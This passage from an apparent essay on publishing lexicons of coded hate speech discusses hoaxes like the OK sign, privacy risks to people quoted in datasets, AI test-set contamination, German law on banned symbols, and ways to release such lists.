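Publication could also lead people to abandon a code for a new one. Bans can do this, as the neo-Nazi code 28 and the Chinese "typos" show. It is much less clear that publication alone does. PeaceTech Lab explained "MTN" in its 2016 lexicon, but the code ranked first in the 2019 edition. Codes also change without being published, so a change after publication doesn't prove that the list caused it. If users do switch, the new code is less useful until they have taught it to their in-group.

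### Hoaxes that become real

In February 2017, users of 4chan started a hoax that the "OK" hand sign secretly meant "white power". They hoped that journalists and activists would believe it and look foolish. Some far-right activists then made the sign to provoke people, and others adopted it sincerely. In March 2019, the man who murdered 51 people at two mosques in Christchurch, New Zealand, made the sign in court. The Anti-Defamation League, a US organization that monitors antisemitism, added it to its database of hate symbols that September, with a warning that most people still use it innocently.

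An entry describing the OK sign as an established white-supremacist code would have been wrong in early 2017, and one dismissing it as a hoax would have been wrong by late 2019. Innocent people can suffer in either case. In 2020, a San Diego utility company fired a worker after a stranger photographed his hand in what looked like the sign. The worker said he had been cracking his knuckles.

Lexicographers can guard against hoaxes by checking whether in-group members used a term among themselves before the press reported on it. If a hoax is already famous, a dated entry that labels it as a hoax is more useful than no entry, because readers will look it up. Resources that accept public contributions, as the English glossary does and Hatebase did, need particular care. A hoax might survive longer in a language with few experts to check it.

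Language models don't solve this problem, because if they learn codes from articles exposing those codes, they could also learn a hoax from articles that reported it as real.

### Exposing the people quoted

Real examples let readers check an entry, but they can link a person to hateful speech. To reduce this risk, Mendelsohn and colleagues chose examples from public figures or anonymous accounts whenever possible, and don't release personal information about anyone who isn't a well-known public figure.

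Silent Signals is harder to make safe because it contains thousands of posts. It names speakers in Congress. For Reddit posts, it lists the forum and date but has no username field, though the text can still contain names and personal details. In one post labelled white supremacist, the writer addresses another user by account name. Another post mentions a child's lactose intolerance. Anyone could also search for a post's exact wording to find out who wrote it.

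Wrong labels make the problem worse. The dataset lists the McKinney speech that objected to anti-Muslim hostility as an example of coded speech, with her name attached. She is a public figure whose full speech is on record, but a private person would find such a mistake harder to correct. This kind of exposure is therefore a demonstrated risk, although I know of no one who has been harmed by being quoted in a dog-whistle dataset.

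European Union data-protection law specially protects information about political opinions, with some exceptions for research. A team can remove names or paraphrase posts, but a paraphrase may lose the wording that made the example useful. *Algospeak, Hiding in the Open* (2026), a study of disguised Covid-19 misinformation, avoids the problem by using statements its researchers wrote themselves. Invented examples are less suitable for a lexicon because they can't show that anyone uses a term as a code.

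### Test answers in training data

If a test set is on the public web, AI companies may collect it as training text. A model trained on it can then repeat the answers without being able to decode new terms. For example, if a test asks for the meanings of 100 codes, and a model has memorized 60 answers and can work out 40% of the rest, it gets 60 + 16 = 76 right. On codes it had never seen, it would score only 40%.

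GPT-4 may already have learned the English glossary from its training data, since example posts did not help it define the glossary's terms. This evidence is indirect and concerns only the glossary entries. Nobody seems to have shown that a particular model memorized the labels in Silent Signals. Mendelsohn and colleagues propose a cleaner experiment, in which researchers would control whether the training data explicitly identified a term as a dog whistle.

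A moderator benefits if a model has memorized the glossary, but a researcher can no longer use the glossary to measure how well the model handles unfamiliar codes. Sabadin and colleagues recommend keeping test sets out of training data and replacing them on a schedule.

### When a list contains illegal symbols

Section 86a of Germany's criminal code punishes the public use of emblems of banned organizations with a fine or up to three years in prison. The ban covers flags, badges, uniforms, slogans and greetings, and close imitations of them. It makes exceptions for civic education, art, research, teaching and reporting on current or historical events, among other purposes. Germany's intelligence agency can therefore print a swastika in an educational brochure, but a shop can't sell it on T-shirts as fashion. In 2007 the Federal Court of Justice also allowed crossed-out swastikas that clearly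 express opposition to Nazism.

The exceptions cover most of what a serious lexicon needs to print. They are less likely to cover a file of banned images with no explanation, so a research team should state its purpose and get legal advice before releasing one.

Most dog whistles aren't illegal in Germany, and 88 isn't normally punishable by itself, but an ordinary-sounding phrase can be. *Alles für Deutschland* ("Everything for Germany") was a slogan of the SA, the Nazi party's paramilitary force. In May 2024, a court in Halle fined Björn Höcke, a leading politician in the Alternative for Germany party, €13,000 for using it in a speech. Höcke said he had not known where it came from. A lexicon entry should therefore give a phrase's legal status, with the country and date, separately from its covert meaning. Otherwise readers may assume that every listed term is illegal, or that any legal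 term is harmless.

### The case for openness

If lists were secret, many people who need to recognise codes couldn't learn them. German teachers and courts would lose their handbooks, and a moderator or a Dinka traveller in South Sudan might not learn that "MTN" can be part of a threat. Benzoni recommends teaching the public how extremist vocabulary reaches larger platforms, which would be difficult without examples.

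Outsiders can't correct a list they can't see. The commentator Riegel could dispute the German intelligence agency's reading of *Ostküste* because the agency had published it. Because C4's blocklist was public, researchers could investigate which pages it had removed. The public learned about the Chinese dataset's rules on satire only through a leak. Platforms that used a secret list would still flag innocent people, who couldn't challenge the entry used against them.

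### Ways to release a list

Projects can release meanings, examples and test labels separately. The table compares four options.

| Option | Main benefit | Main drawback | Projects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open release | Anyone can use and check it | Does little to prevent misuse, exposure or leakage | Mendelsohn and colleagues; Kruk and colleagues |
| Access on request | Makes casual misuse and leakage less likely | Excludes many teachers, volunteers and affected people | de Kock and colleagues; *Algospeak, Hiding in the Open* |
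| Meanings without real examples | Protects the people quoted | Readers can't check the evidence | None in full |
| Public lexicon with a hidden test set | Readers can check the meanings, and test scores are more reliable | Someone has to run and renew the test | None that I found |

De Kock and colleagues offer their models and datasets to verified researchers on request. *Algospeak, Hiding in the Open* sets stricter conditions, requiring researchers to document that their work concerns safety, governance or reducing harm, and to promise to handle the data appropriately. It also withholds detailed instructions for the most effective ways to evade detection.

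How well such checks work depends on who gets approved. A volunteer monitor in South Sudan may have no university to vouch for them, while a researcher who works for a censor could describe the work as online safety. Access can also end when the team that provides it moves on to other work, as happened with Hatebase.

*Beyond Surface Forms* publishes some details and withholds others. Its public data omits account identifiers, and also omits TikTok text because of a data-sharing agreement. The paper mostly uses well-known examples and describes the most sensitive codes only in general terms. Similarly, the Decoding Hate team plans to restrict only detailed searches.

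A public lexicon with a hidden test set seems best for terms that are already widely known. Teachers and affected people could read and challenge the entries, and researchers could test models on posts whose labels had never been published online. If only a closed group knows a code, a team might first share the entry with moderators and people at risk, then publish it once the code has spread.

The hidden set would need to be fairly large. Sabadin and colleagues calculate that if a system normally errs in 10% of cases, a test needs about 200 cases per language to have an 80% chance of detecting a language in which the error rate is 10 percentage points higher. Detecting a difference of 5 points takes about 800 cases. These numbers apply separately to coded and innocent uses, so even the less sensitive test would need about 400 labelled posts in each language. The maintainers would also have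 to replace these posts regularly, because a company that runs its model on its own servers can record every question it receives.
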